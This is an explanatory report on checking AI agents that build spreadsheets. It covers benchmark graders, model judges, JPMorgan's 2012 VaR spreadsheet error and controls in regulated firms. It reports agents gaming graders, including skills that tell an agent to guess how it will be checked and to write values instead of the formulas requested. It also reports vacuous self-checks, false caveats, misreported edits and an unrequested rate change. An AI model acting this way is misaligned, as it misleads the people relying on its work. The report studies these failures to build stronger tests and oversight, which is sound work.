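Different models can still make the same mistake. On Thorne's triangle sheet, every model missed the same two errors, which returned the wrong variable for the shortest and middle sides. In FLARE, all 16 models in the results failed a logic puzzle about assigning five astronauts to five jobs, and 12 gave the same wrong answer. If three models from three companies approve a formula, their agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

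The material given to the reviewer probably matters as much as the choice of model. If the agent misread a source, its summary repeats the mistake. In the product example from GDP.xlsx, a reviewer given only GPT 6 Astra's answer could not have known that its caveat about the certification was false. The reviewer needs the original request, the source documents and the workbook, but not the agent's covering message.

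An AI reviewer also needs the definitions behind the calculations. FLARE includes a question about a month's interest by the "bank method", which Thorne explains in two ways. Both use a 360-day year, but one counts every month as 30 days and the other counts the actual days. On a $100,000 loan at 6%, January's interest is $500 by the first definition and $516.67 by the second. Thorne marked five models wrong for dividing the annual rate by 12, which is correct under the first definition. A reviewer that doesn't know which definition the lender uses can't tell whether either figure is wrong.

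### Listing, computing and deciding

In FinED-Bench, the model found more errors than the students, but the students' warnings were far more reliable. These results suggest having the model list suspect cells, a program do the arithmetic and test what it can, and a person decide which cells are wrong.

The reviewer model should work in a new conversation on a read-only copy. For a large workbook, it can take a few related sheets at a time, followed by a separate pass over the links between them. A request might read:

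> Review the attached workbook without changing it. The original request and the planning memo are also attached. For each suspect cell, give its address, its current formula, what you think is wrong, and the sentence or cell in the sources that supports your view. If a calculation would settle the question, write out the calculation but don't work out the result. List any sheets you did not read.

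The program recalculates the file and confirms that each quoted formula is really in the cell and each quoted sentence really in the source. Then it runs the calculations. Suppose an agent built the Model sheet from a planning memo and wrote the total in F2 one column short. The review might go like this:

| Cell | Model's reason | Program's result | Person's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 | The total leaves out the fourth quarter | `SUM(B2:E2)` gives 431.0125, and the cell shows 315.25 | Correct it |
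| D3 | The cost should be 66.51 | 110.25 × 0.6 = 66.15, which matches the cell | Dismiss |
| B2 | A typed number stands among formulas | The memo gives 100 as opening revenue | Keep, and label it as an input |
| `Inputs!B2` | The memo gives 5% as a yearly rate, but the model applies it every quarter | The quoted sentence is in the memo | Ask the memo's writer |

The last row shows why the review is worth doing. The formulas are consistent across the spreadsheet row, so static analysis finds no error, and every total agrees. If the memo means 5% a year, the year's revenue should be about 407, not 431.

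The program can dismiss D3 without human review. For the last row, it can confirm only that the sentence exists, so a person has to decide what its writer meant. The person also makes the corrections, or has the agent make them one at a time and compares the files after each.

A workbook can still contain errors when the AI reviewer reports none, given that GPT-5 missed half the errors in short English documents. The recipient can estimate how many errors the reviewer misses by seeding a workbook with known errors, as for human reviewers. Running the reviewer on a workbook that people have already checked thoroughly shows how many false alarms to expect. Both tests take little effort to repeat, so a team can rerun them whenever the model changes.

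## Testing an agent: why graders that compare outputs miss silent errors

A team can test a reviewer by planting errors in a workbook. To test an agent that builds workbooks, the team has to give it tasks and score the files it returns. The grader is the program, AI model or person that scores them. Many published scores for spreadsheet agents come from graders that compare the numbers in the returned file with those in a reference file. A workbook can pass that comparison even if its totals are pasted in as fixed numbers, other sheets are damaged or nobody can follow its formulas.

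### How the comparison works

Each of the 912 tasks in the first SpreadsheetBench has an answer range. In one task, the agent must extract part of a text string from each cell in a column and put the results in B3 to B14. The grader compares the values stored in that range of the returned file with those in the same cells of the reference file.

Ma and colleagues also made extra versions of the input files with different values, about three workbooks per task. A script that writes 431.0125 regardless of the inputs will fail on the other versions. But a script that adds up each file's figures in Python and writes the sum will pass on all of them, although none of the files it returns contains a formula.

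Suppose the task is to fill in the Total column on the Model sheet, with F2 to F4 as the answer range. The comparison is good at catching a formula that stops one column short, because 315.25 doesn't match 431.0125. It gives the wrong result for these six files:

| File the agent returns | Result | What is wrong with the result |
|---|---|---|
| The three correct totals, typed in as numbers | Pass | The totals won't change when an input does |
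| `=F2*0.4` in F4 | Pass | The profit is right only while the cost ratio is 60% |
| Correct formulas, but the script deleted a note in A6 | Pass | The damage is outside the answer range |
| One long formula in F4 that bypasses the quarterly figures | Pass | A reviewer would struggle to check it |
| Correct formulas in column G, after an empty column | Fail | The layout is reasonable |
| Correct formulas in F2 to F4, saved with openpyxl | Fail, unless the grader recalculates first | The stored values are empty, but Excel would fill them in |

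The long formula in the fourth row could be `=B2*(1-Inputs!B3)*(1+(1+Inputs!B2)*(1+(1+Inputs!B2)*(1+(1+Inputs!B2))))`. It gives 172.405 and updates correctly when either input changes. But if someone replaces the second quarter's forecast revenue with the actual figure, the quarterly profits change but F4 stays the same.

Companies that sell spreadsheet agents have an interest in finding correct files that a grader has marked wrong. GPT for Work proposed 21 corrections to SpreadsheetBench's grading: six for misnamed files, six for errors in the evaluation and nine for instructions that could be read more than one way. For example, one instruction says to delete the blank rows above a certain cell, which could mean rows that are entirely empty or rows where only column A is blank. The SpreadsheetBench team accepted four of the 21 corrections.

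A larger clean-up produced a verified set of 400 tasks. Shortcut (2025), another maker of a spreadsheet agent, ran its own agent on each task several times and gave priority to tasks where the agent's answer was stable but failed. Outside specialists then reviewed every task. This procedure is better at finding correct files that fail than faulty files that pass, because a pass doesn't trigger a closer look. The reviewers also removed tasks they couldn't make reliable to grade, so the set leaves out some of the ambiguity of real requests.

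*SpreadsheetBench 2* fixes the third fault in the table by failing any task in which the agent alters a cell that should have stayed the same. For most tasks it still compares values, so typed-in totals can pass. For charts, a model checks an image of the chart against a list of statements, and according to the benchmark's website, any score above 70% counts as correct. A chart that satisfies eight of ten statements therefore passes, even if one of the two it fails is about the data it plots.

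### Grading the formulas as well as the numbers

Comparing cells by address also limits which tasks a test can include. The average task in *SpreadsheetBench 2* changes 593.5 cells, and comparing them by address works because the starting workbook fixes the layout. An agent that builds a workbook from scratch chooses its own layout, so its cells don't line up with those in the reference file.

*MBABench*, from Columbia Business School, has an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade such workbooks against written criteria. The tasks come from financial modelling competitions and a training course. The criteria fall into three groups. Accuracy covers the results, starting values and signs, and whether the agent did everything the task required. Formula covers hardcoded values, ranges, absolute references, the handling of errors such as division by zero, and readable logic. Format covers sheet structure,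 number formats, colours and alignment. The model compares the agent's workbook with a reference solution and marks each criterion pass or fail, giving the location of any fault.

Claude Code had the best score on easy tasks, which need no deep financial knowledge, with 92.4 out of 100. OpenAI's Codex had the best score on medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates couldn't do without help from an experienced modeller, with 72.6. Most agents spent more time on the harder tasks, but their scores still fell. The scores are weighted averages over the criteria, so 72.6 doesn't mean that 73% of the workbooks were usable.

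A comparison of values would have missed two of the problems the judge found. The first is the off-by-one range described earlier, where a Claude agent added up the wrong four quarters and still got the expected answer. The judge failed the workbook for a logical error and noted that the answers were "coincidentally unaffected". In the second, the agent had to simulate trading over more than 1,000 rows. It ran the simulation outside Excel and pasted in the results, which were correct. The judge failed this workbook too, because nobody could audit it without formulas. An output comparison would also have passed most of the values that the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro typed in.

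A model judge also makes mistakes, so five finance professionals and MBAs spent over 700 hours writing criteria, planting errors and grading. The judge's verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert annotations, but most of those annotations probably concerned sound work, so the figure probably overstates how well the judge finds faults. *MBABench* also reports a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.85. If F1 treats a fault as the positive case, the three figures imply that the judge missed about a fifth of the faults and wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound items.

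It did better on planted errors, catching 50 of 54. The four it missed included both misused absolute references. This is a serious weakness, because a missing dollar sign can make a whole row wrong.

### MBABench-2.0: programmed checks and a model judge

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a successor, MBABench-2.0. Finance experts wrote its 101 tasks from scratch, and they estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. Fixed rules check 20 of its 129 criteria, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol checks the other 109. Some criteria apply only to certain kinds of financial model.

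The most important rule is that an agent fails if any final answer is wrong, missing, or typed in as a number without a formula. The agent puts its answers in a sheet of questions included with each task and lays out the rest of the file as it likes. This allows a strict comparison without punishing an unusual layout. Harmless differences, such as a percentage written as a fraction, don't count as errors, but an answer in thousands instead of millions does.

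Agents also receive a page of house standards, like a firm's internal guidelines, that settles conventions such as whether costs are entered as negative numbers. Without this page, the judge would have to decide whether each convention an agent chose was acceptable. Agents don't see the grading criteria.

Requiring a workbook to meet every criterion would be unfair because the judge sometimes flags sound work. Experts who graded 12 real attempts found that the judge had wrongly flagged 1.82% of the criteria the workbooks met. With 109 criteria, a flawless workbook would get two false flags on average and would have none only 13.5% of the time. The pass rule therefore allows up to eight violations, with a separate limit for each level of importance. For example, it allows only one violation among the 12 most important criteria. The final answers must all be right. Under this rule, a flawless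 workbook passes 94.6% of the time.

The tolerance also lets some faulty workbooks through, so Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper limit on the share of acceptable workbooks. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Each agent had one attempt per task, and with 101 tasks the best agent's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 24%.

Comparing only the answers would make the agents look much better. The most accurate agent got every answer right on 59% of the tasks rated medium or harder, and the top agents solved most of the easy ones. Part of the gap between 59% and 16% comes from criteria that cover details such as print areas, but part comes from silent errors. The ten-year daily model described earlier, for example, had correct answers to all 130 questions but broke when the graders changed key inputs.

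MBABench-2.0 also reports a weighted score, but an agent that returned the starting workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because that file already meets many of the criteria on structure and format. There is no human baseline, so the 16% can't show whether agents are better or worse than people at these tasks. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would depend too much on who took part, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work.

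### How the grader shapes the agent

Developers often improve an agent by running it on a benchmark and revising its instructions based on the results, so whatever the grader rewards ends up in the instructions. For example, the *EFFICIENTSKILL* experiment described earlier produced a skill that told Claude Opus 5.5 to write values even when the user had asked for a formula.

*MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Huawei that rewrites a skill after analysing records of the agent's attempts. The paper tests it on the 400 verified SpreadsheetBench tasks. Each task has one starting workbook and one reference file, so the test lacks even the protection of checking a solution on several versions of the input.

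| Instructions | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 51.3% |
| Initial skill | 48.0% |
| Skill revised from records of attempts | 55.3% |
| Skill revised from records and scores | 57.2% |

Both revised skills tell the agent to calculate results in Python and write them as plain values if the workbook "will be judged from saved/cached values". This is sensible for an agent that uses openpyxl. The version revised with scores also tells the agent to keep a formula if the user asks for a reusable one, and to say so when it writes plain values. The two versions' scores differ by 1.9 points, which is within the variation between runs, so it is unclear whether these limits helped or hurt the score.

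Even the more careful skill tells the agent to "decide whether the grader will check formula text or saved cell values". Office work has no grader, and an agent shouldn't be trying to guess how somebody will check its file.

*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) derived different instructions from the same benchmark. The method revises the prompts of two agents in turn, a solver that does the tasks and a grader that scores them. The grader's scores and criticism guide the revisions, and the method uses the reference answers only to choose the best version at the end. With Claude Opus 4.8, the solver's pass rate rose from 72.6% to 84.7%.

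The solver's final prompt tells it to "keep live formulas live" when it moves or sorts data, to change only the intended cells, and to remove any helper cells. The grader's prompt tells it to work out the expected result before opening the output, then compare the output with the input file cell by cell to find unintended changes. Revising the solver against the benchmark's own grader also gave 84.7%, so the rules on formulas apparently did not lower the score.

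Different tools probably explain much of the contrast with *MindMemOS*. The solver in *DUET* edits the workbook through Excel, which stores each formula's result, so the grader gives a formula the same credit as a number. A team that wants an agent to write formulas needs a grader that recalculates each file before reading it.

*DUET*'s design still reflects how the benchmark is graded. The questions come from forums, where people ask how to do something, but the grader scores only the edited file. In the solver's prompt, a question such as "What formula should go in G4?" therefore counts as an instruction to edit the workbook. A user who only wanted an explanation would get an unrequested change.

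### Weaknesses of model judges

Testing a judge on planted errors overstates its accuracy. For MBABench-2.0, the task authors made a clean and a faulty example for each of the 109 judged criteria, and the judge missed 3.4% of the planted faults. On 12 real attempts, it missed 11.1% of the faults.

The choice of judge model also affects scores. Poeltl and colleagues regraded 303 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge, which lowered scores by 1.9 points on average but left the ranking of the three agents unchanged. They found no sign that either judge favoured agents from its own developer.

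Judges do much worse without detailed criteria. Gao and colleagues collected 95 pairs of workbooks, each with one that had passed its SpreadsheetBench task and one that had failed. The judge scored each workbook separately, and the researchers counted how often the passing workbook got the higher score, with half credit for a tie. Guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 71.9% with an empty prompt and 72.8% with the prompt that *DUET* produced. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 45% with the empty prompt and 55% with the *DUET* prompt.

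The same model judges MBABench-2.0, where it agreed with the experts on 96.4% of the criteria. The two figures measure different things, and some of the disagreements in *DUET* may be errors in the benchmark, since each workbook was labelled correct or incorrect by the benchmark's own comparison. Still, the contrast is a reason to ask a model many narrow questions, such as whether any formula contains a typed number, rather than for a mark out of ten.

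Appearance can also mislead a judge. Gao and colleagues built another 34 pairs in which the worse workbook looked more complete because it had more filled and formatted cells. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the reference preference in 68.4% of these with an empty prompt and 78.5% after revision. An automatic evaluator produced the reference preferences, and no person checked them or Claude's judgments.

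Some grading failures come from how the grade is written, not from the grader's judgement. The grader's prompt for these tasks includes a warning that some earlier grades were lost because the model had written them in a form the surrounding program couldn't read. In one case, the grader described a workbook as excellent and fully verified, but the program found no score and recorded a middling default. A test should report a missing score as missing instead of substituting a default.

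### What expert preference measures

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, instead has experts compare two deliverables for the same task and say which they prefer. Experts can judge qualities that are hard to write down as criteria, and they can accept any reasonable layout. But this method is expensive to repeat, and Poeltl and colleagues also find it hard to reproduce.

When a grader chooses between two workbooks, one wins even if both are wrong. In *DUET*, an automatic version of this comparison preferred the solver's file to a professional's in 52.2% of cases. The solver was therefore about level with the professionals by this measure, but the result doesn't show how many of the solver's or the professionals' workbooks contained errors.

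Experts also miss silent errors. In the experiments described earlier, professionals who were looking for planted errors found about 72% of them. Someone comparing two large workbooks has twice as much to read and no reason to suspect a particular cell, so they could easily prefer a neat file with a wrong total to an untidy one that is correct.

### Building a better test

A team choosing an agent can combine these methods and apply them to its own past work, which is less likely than a public benchmark to be in a model's training data. Each task needs the original files, the request and a reference workbook that people have checked. The request should name a few cells for the final answers and leave the rest of the layout open. It should also state the conventions that matter, such as signs and units, as the house standards in MBABench-2.0 do.

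The grader recalculates the returned file in Excel and compares the answers with the reference, allowing for rounding. It then changes the inputs in both files and compares the answers again. This tests whether the finished file itself works, whereas SpreadsheetBench's several input versions test whether the agent's method works on new data. With growth at 8% and the cost ratio at 70%, the year's profit on the Model sheet should be 135.18, but the typed-in total still shows 172.405 and `=F2*0.4` gives 180.24.

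Changing some intermediate figures also helps. For example, typing 90 over the second quarter's revenue should lower the year's profit, but the long formula in F4 fails this test because it never uses that cell.

If the task started from an existing workbook, the grader then compares everything outside the requested area with the original, including hidden sheets, validation rules and comments, and so finds the deleted note.

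A program can check much of a workbook's structure without a language model, including whether each answer cell contains a formula that traces back to the input cells, whether any formula contains typed numbers outside an agreed list, and whether the sheet has error values. The agent's own checks shouldn't count as evidence. On one MBABench-2.0 task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the overall flag could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken.

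That leaves the model judge with questions that need judgement, such as whether a reader can follow the logic or whether the method fits the request. When the answer is a written report, the criteria should also cover completeness, as the GDP.xlsx criteria do. The team should test the judge on planted errors and on real files that people have graded, and report how many faults it missed in each set.

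When a fault is rare, many of even a good judge's warnings are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workbooks break a rule, and the judge has the error rates found on real attempts in MBABench-2.0. It would correctly flag about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 17 of the other 950, so more than a quarter of its warnings would be false. A person should read the flagged cases before the team rejects an agent because of them.

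The number of tasks limits what a test can show. If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. After 60 clean passes, it could still be nearly 5%. Running each task several times shows how much the results vary, but it doesn't replace a wider range of tasks.

The team should hold out some test tasks and leave the grading method out of the agent's instructions. If someone revises those instructions after every failed test, scores on the familiar tasks will rise whether or not the workbooks improve, and only the held-out tasks will show whether they have.

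## Setting controls in regulated firms

A bank or listed company has to check its spreadsheets and show auditors and regulators that somebody checked them. Such firms use the term end-user computing (EUC) for spreadsheets and similar tools that business staff build outside the IT department's controls. The case that risk managers cite most often is JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss, which involved spreadsheets that had passed formal approval.

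### JPMorgan's 2012 loss

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely borrowers are to default. In January 2012 the portfolio pushed the office over its limit for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose in a day with, for example, 95% confidence. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model, which appeared to halve its VaR immediately (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*).

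The new model ran on a series of Excel workbooks that staff filled in by copying and pasting, according to the bank's 2013 report on the losses, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. An investor's blog post, *How JPMorgan lost over $4B* (2013), reproduces the report's passages on the errors. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeler meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so every movement came out at half the intended size. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the result should have been 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 10 / 210, or 4.8%.

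Both movements are believable, but working out one row by hand would have exposed the error, since a rise from 100 to 110 is 10%.

The model also used the same price for several days in a row for positions that rarely traded, which made them look less volatile than they were. On 10 April a spreadsheet error left that day's $400 million loss out of the VaR. Staff in the investment bank noticed and the office promptly corrected the figure, but everyone treated the error as a one-off and looked no further. The bank found the implementation errors in early May and went back to the old model.

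JPMorgan Chase's independent Model Review Group examined the model before approving it. But the bank acknowledged in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that the group concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the Chief Investment Office, and relied on that office to make sure the model ran properly. The employee who entered the daily data reported to the modeler, who reported to a trader. In an email, the trader urged the modeler to "keep the pressure on" the reviewers. The bank found some evidence that the review group hurried as a result, and may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws.

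The losses reached $6.2 billion and regulators imposed $1.02 billion in penalties, but it is unclear how much the spreadsheet error contributed. The bank listed the VaR model last of its five findings, after poor trading decisions, too little scrutiny, weak risk management and limits that were too broad. It expected even a correct version of the model to show a lower VaR, so the formula error doesn't explain the whole drop by half, even though the error also involved a factor of two. The bank couldn't establish when the error entered the calculation, whether it affected every instrument, or how far changes in correlation offset it. The traders and their managers also disregarded several other risk measures.

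Senior management had temporarily raised the firm-wide VaR limit because it expected the new model to lower VaR. A correct figure might have prompted questions earlier. The error seems to have weakened one of several warnings, and the bank might well have lost billions even without the error.

In a separate accounting failure, traders valued their positions too favourably, and the bank later cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million and reported a material weakness in its valuation controls.

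### Which rules bind and which advise

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a listed company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on it. Under these rules, a material weakness is a gap in control that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. The section doesn't mention spreadsheets, but it covers any workbook that helps produce the accounts. A company can therefore have a material weakness even if every number in the workbook is right, because nobody had a reliable way to catch a wrong one.

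| Rule | Who it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Companies listed in the US, with lighter duties for smaller ones | Binding law |
| US guidance on model risk (April 2026) | Mostly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Advice |
| UK model risk principles, SS1/23 (in effect since May 2024) | Banks, building societies and large investment firms approved to use internal models for capital | Supervisory expectation, which the regulator reviews |
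| Basel principles on risk data, BCBS 239 (2013) | The largest international banks | No legal force until national supervisors apply them |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other bank regulators, supersedes the 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which policies written before 2026 will cite. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the new guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. After its 2012 loss, for example, JPMorgan had to accept binding consent orders from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

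The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets". The exclusion depends on the calculation rather than the file type, so a VaR model in Excel still counts as a model, but a workbook that adds up branch costs doesn't.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly, and tells banks to rely on their own risk management for tools it doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. When a US bank's agent edits a statistical model, the guidance therefore covers the model but not the agent. If an agent builds a workbook of plain arithmetic, the guidance covers neither the workbook nor the agent.

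The UK rules cover simpler calculations as well as models. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) lists EUC tools among the quantitative methods that firms should test for correct implementation and use. The full framework applies to models. Firms should consider applying the relevant parts of it to complex, fixed-rule calculations that aren't models but materially affect decisions. For other calculations, the regulator generally expects "sound and clearly documented management controls". The example workbook's forecast would need at least those controls if a UK bank used it for a business decision.

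The UK also defines a model more broadly, including methods whose output is words or recommendations. The Prudential Regulation Authority told firms it chose this wording to cover AI systems with qualitative output. An agent that drafts a report used for decisions would seem to fit this definition, so the same tool could count as a model in the UK but fall outside the US guidance.

Under the Basel principles, a bank that relies on desktop tools like spreadsheets for its risk data should have effective safeguards, such as end-user computing (EUC) policies.

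### Running an EUC programme

The UK principles describe a life cycle for models that firms can adapt for spreadsheets, though none of these texts sets out a complete spreadsheet programme.

The first step is an inventory that records each workbook's purpose and actual use, its assumptions and known limits, its owner, the date and findings of its last review, and the date of its next one. A script can search shared folders for workbooks and list the links between them, which shows where an error in one file would spread. The owners have to add which workbooks matter, because a script can't determine that.

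Next comes a risk tier, based on how much depends on the workbook and how complicated it is. A firm might use these:

| Tier | Typical workbook | Minimum control |
|---|---|---|
| High | Feeds the accounts, a regulatory return or a large decision | Independent review before first use and after any formula change, and checks on every run |
| Medium | Supports internal reports or routine pricing | Independent review of new and changed formulas |
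| Low | Personal or one-off calculations | The owner's own checks |

Simple workbooks can belong in the top tier. The £5.2 million mistake at Conviviality, the drinks group described earlier, was an arithmetic error. Someone other than the workbook's owner should confirm the tier, because a lower tier means less work for the owner.

Access controls limit who can change the file. Staff who only need the result get a read-only copy, and only a few people can edit the approved version.

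Under version and change control, nobody edits the approved version directly. A person who wants a change makes it in a copy and writes down the reason, and the copy replaces the approved version only after a review. Firms can identify each version by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes when the contents do. Saving a file in Excel can change it even if nobody has edited it, so the team should recalculate and save the file before calculating the hash.

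An independent reviewer then checks the workbook, using the methods described in the section on human reviewers. After the loss, JPMorgan told its Model Review Group to judge the soundness of a model's operating environment as well as its method, and business units had to test models independently and monitor them in use. For a workbook, this means the reviewer also watches someone do a real monthly update, including the copying and pasting.

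The review also needs a record, because an auditor can't test a control without evidence that it was carried out. The record should go beyond a tick beside "reviewed" and give the reviewer's name, the date, the hash, the sheets and formulas read, the errors found and what happened to each.

Finally, the firm retires workbooks it no longer needs. It moves them to a read-only archive, redirects any links that still point to them, and keeps their inventory entries with the reason for retirement. Otherwise, someone may open last year's version and continue working from it.

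There is little evidence on how well firms follow EUC programmes. The nearest official measure covers risk data in general. In November 2023, almost eight years after the deadline for the largest banks, the Basel Committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it had assessed fully complied with its risk data principles. Even the best-resourced banks evidently find this work hard, but the figure doesn't show how many had poor spreadsheet controls. Nobody seems to have tested whether EUC programmes reduce errors.

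### When an agent writes the file

The sensible owner of an agent-produced workbook is the person who relies on the agent to produce it, named in the inventory before the first run. The agent can't be the owner, because an owner has to answer for the result. Under the UK principles, a model's owner is the individual accountable for its development, implementation and use, and users are accountable for keeping within its limits. The board and senior management remain responsible for models that come from outside the firm, so buying the agent from a vendor doesn't change this.

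The log should let a stranger work out what happened. It needs:

- the request, with any standing instructions or skills the agent loaded
- the hashes of every file the agent received and returned
- the agent's name, the version of the underlying model and the account it ran under
- the code it ran or the actions it took
- a comparison of the returned file with the original, made by a separate program

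Comparing the edited file with the approved version is the most useful control, because an agent may summarise its edits incorrectly, and edits made by a script that writes to the file without opening Excel won't appear in Excel's record of changes. The agent needs its own account so that its edits don't appear under an employee's name, and that account should not be able to change the log, the approved version or the comparison program.

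Financial firms separate the maker of a transaction from its checker. The simplest way to breach this separation with agents is to have one build the workbook and a second, running on the same model, approve it. The two may share a misreading, as the section on AI reviewers explained. Federal Reserve guidance also requires "effective challenge", which it describes as the work of objective experts who have enough independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. No agent meets this requirement, because an AI reviewer can list suspect cells but can't hold up a filing against the wishes of a senior trader. That takes a person who doesn't report to whoever wants the file approved.

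Having that person in place isn't enough if files arrive faster than anyone can read them. Suppose a firm's reviewers have 120 hours a month and spend three hours on each of 40 workbooks. Agents then raise the output to 200 workbooks, which would take 600 hours to review at the same rate. The reviewers could stay within 120 hours by spending six hours on each of the ten most important workbooks, one hour on each of the next 40, and eight minutes on each of the remaining 150. In eight minutes, a reviewer can read the results of automatic checks but do little else.

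This works only if the tiers are right and the 150 minor files don't feed the important ones. If the important files alone need more than 120 hours of review, the firm has to produce fewer of them or hire more reviewers. JPMorgan seems to have pressed its existing reviewers to go faster instead.

### Validating each run or only the process

A firm can validate an ordinary program once and then control changes to it, because the same input gives the same output. An agent given the same request twice may build two different workbooks. Testing the agent on past work shows how often it fails, but not whether this month's file is wrong.

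As the previous section showed, an agent that passes 60 tests in a row could still have a true failure rate of nearly 5%. At 5%, a firm using it for a monthly return would have a 46% chance of at least one faulty file in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). At 1%, the chance would be 11%. So for a high-tier workbook, the firm needs to test the process before first use and also check every file.

Recurring work takes less checking if the agent writes a script that loads each month's data into an approved workbook. People can validate the script and freeze it. The firm then runs the same code every month, so the agent's variability no longer affects the result. A new validation is needed only when somebody changes the code, the workbook or the layout of the source data.

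If an agent does the work each month, a change to the underlying model is a change to the process, even if nobody in the firm made it. Banks raised a related problem when the Prudential Regulation Authority consulted on its principles. Some of the 26 respondents complained that automatically retesting every model that recalibrates itself would take too much computing and might not be practical. The regulator merged the retesting expectation into its general one on model changes, but kept its reasoning that many small, untested changes can add up to a large one.

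The other objections were also mostly about burden. Seven respondents found the rules on tiers too prescriptive, and several feared that the clause on complex fixed-rule calculations would cover methods that nobody had treated as models. The regulator let firms choose their own measures of complexity. It answered the concern about fixed-rule calculations with examples of what it had in mind, such as electronic trading systems and systems for detecting financial crime, which are very different from an ordinary workbook. It also narrowed the principles to firms with approved internal models, though this was because it had not yet settled its rules for smaller banks.

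US regulators have gone further in easing their rules. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate models every year. The 2026 guidance allows a bank to do little more with an immaterial model than identify it and watch for changes in its use.

Cost is a good reason not to fully review every minor workbook, but a weaker reason not to retest an agent after an update, because a program can rerun a fixed set of past tasks and compare the answers overnight. Vendors rarely disclose how their models work, and the UK regulator accepts that their documentation will be less detailed than a bank's own. It still expects firms to validate their own use of the product, and rerunning past tasks does that.

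### A monthly return edited by an agent

Take an invented bank that files a monthly return on its liquidity coverage ratio. The ratio divides the bank's liquid assets by the cash that could leave in a 30-day crisis, and must normally be at least 100%. To keep the example short, it ignores cash coming in. The approved workbook multiplies each type of deposit by a fixed rate set by the rules:

| Item (£ million) | Balance | Rate | Correct outflow | Outflow in the agent's file |
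|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable retail deposits | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other retail deposits | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 400 |
| Corporate deposits | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | 3,800 | 3,400 |

Liquid assets are £4,560 million, so the correct ratio is 120.0%. The agent entered the month's four balances correctly, as its task required, but it also changed the rate for other retail deposits from 10% to 5%, perhaps to match the row above. The file shows a ratio of 134.1%, which is well above the minimum and formatted like last month's.

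The workbook only multiplies, adds and divides, so it isn't a model under the US guidance. It still goes in the high tier, because the bank files the result with its regulator. The process runs like this:

| Step | Who acts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Save last month's approved workbook and the ledger extract as read-only files | Owner in the treasury department | Hashes of both files |
| Enter the four balances in a copy | Agent, under its own account | Request, model version and actions |
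| Recalculate, compare with last month's file, and match the balances to the ledger | Program the agent can't edit | List of differences |
| Explain every difference or reject the file | Owner | Decision on each item |
| Recalculate the ratio from the ledger and the published rates | Reviewer outside treasury | The reviewer's own calculation |
| Approve the filing | Senior manager | Signature against the final hash |

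The comparison of formulas and typed values lists five changed cells where the owner expected four, so the file does not move on to review. The owner restores the 10% by hand, which is safer than asking the agent to try again, and reruns the comparison. The reviewer calculates 120.0% from the ledger without opening the agent's file, and the senior manager signs off on one file, identified by its hash. Before the bank submits the return, somebody confirms that the uploaded file has the same hash.

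If the reviewer had used the rates in the workbook instead of the published ones, the second check would also have failed to catch a missed rate change. If the review isn't finished by the deadline, the owner should enter the four balances by hand in last month's approved file, which takes a few minutes.

The bank still has to deal with the cause. JPMorgan's staff corrected the error of 10 April but left worse ones in the model. Here the owner looks for the same change in earlier returns and in any other workbook with these rates that the agent has updated. If an earlier filing was wrong, the bank has to tell its regulator. The owner then locks the rate cells, adds a check that compares them with the published table, and records the error in the inventory. Last, the owner considers whether to keep using an agent to enter four numbers, since a validated script would do it the same way every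 month.
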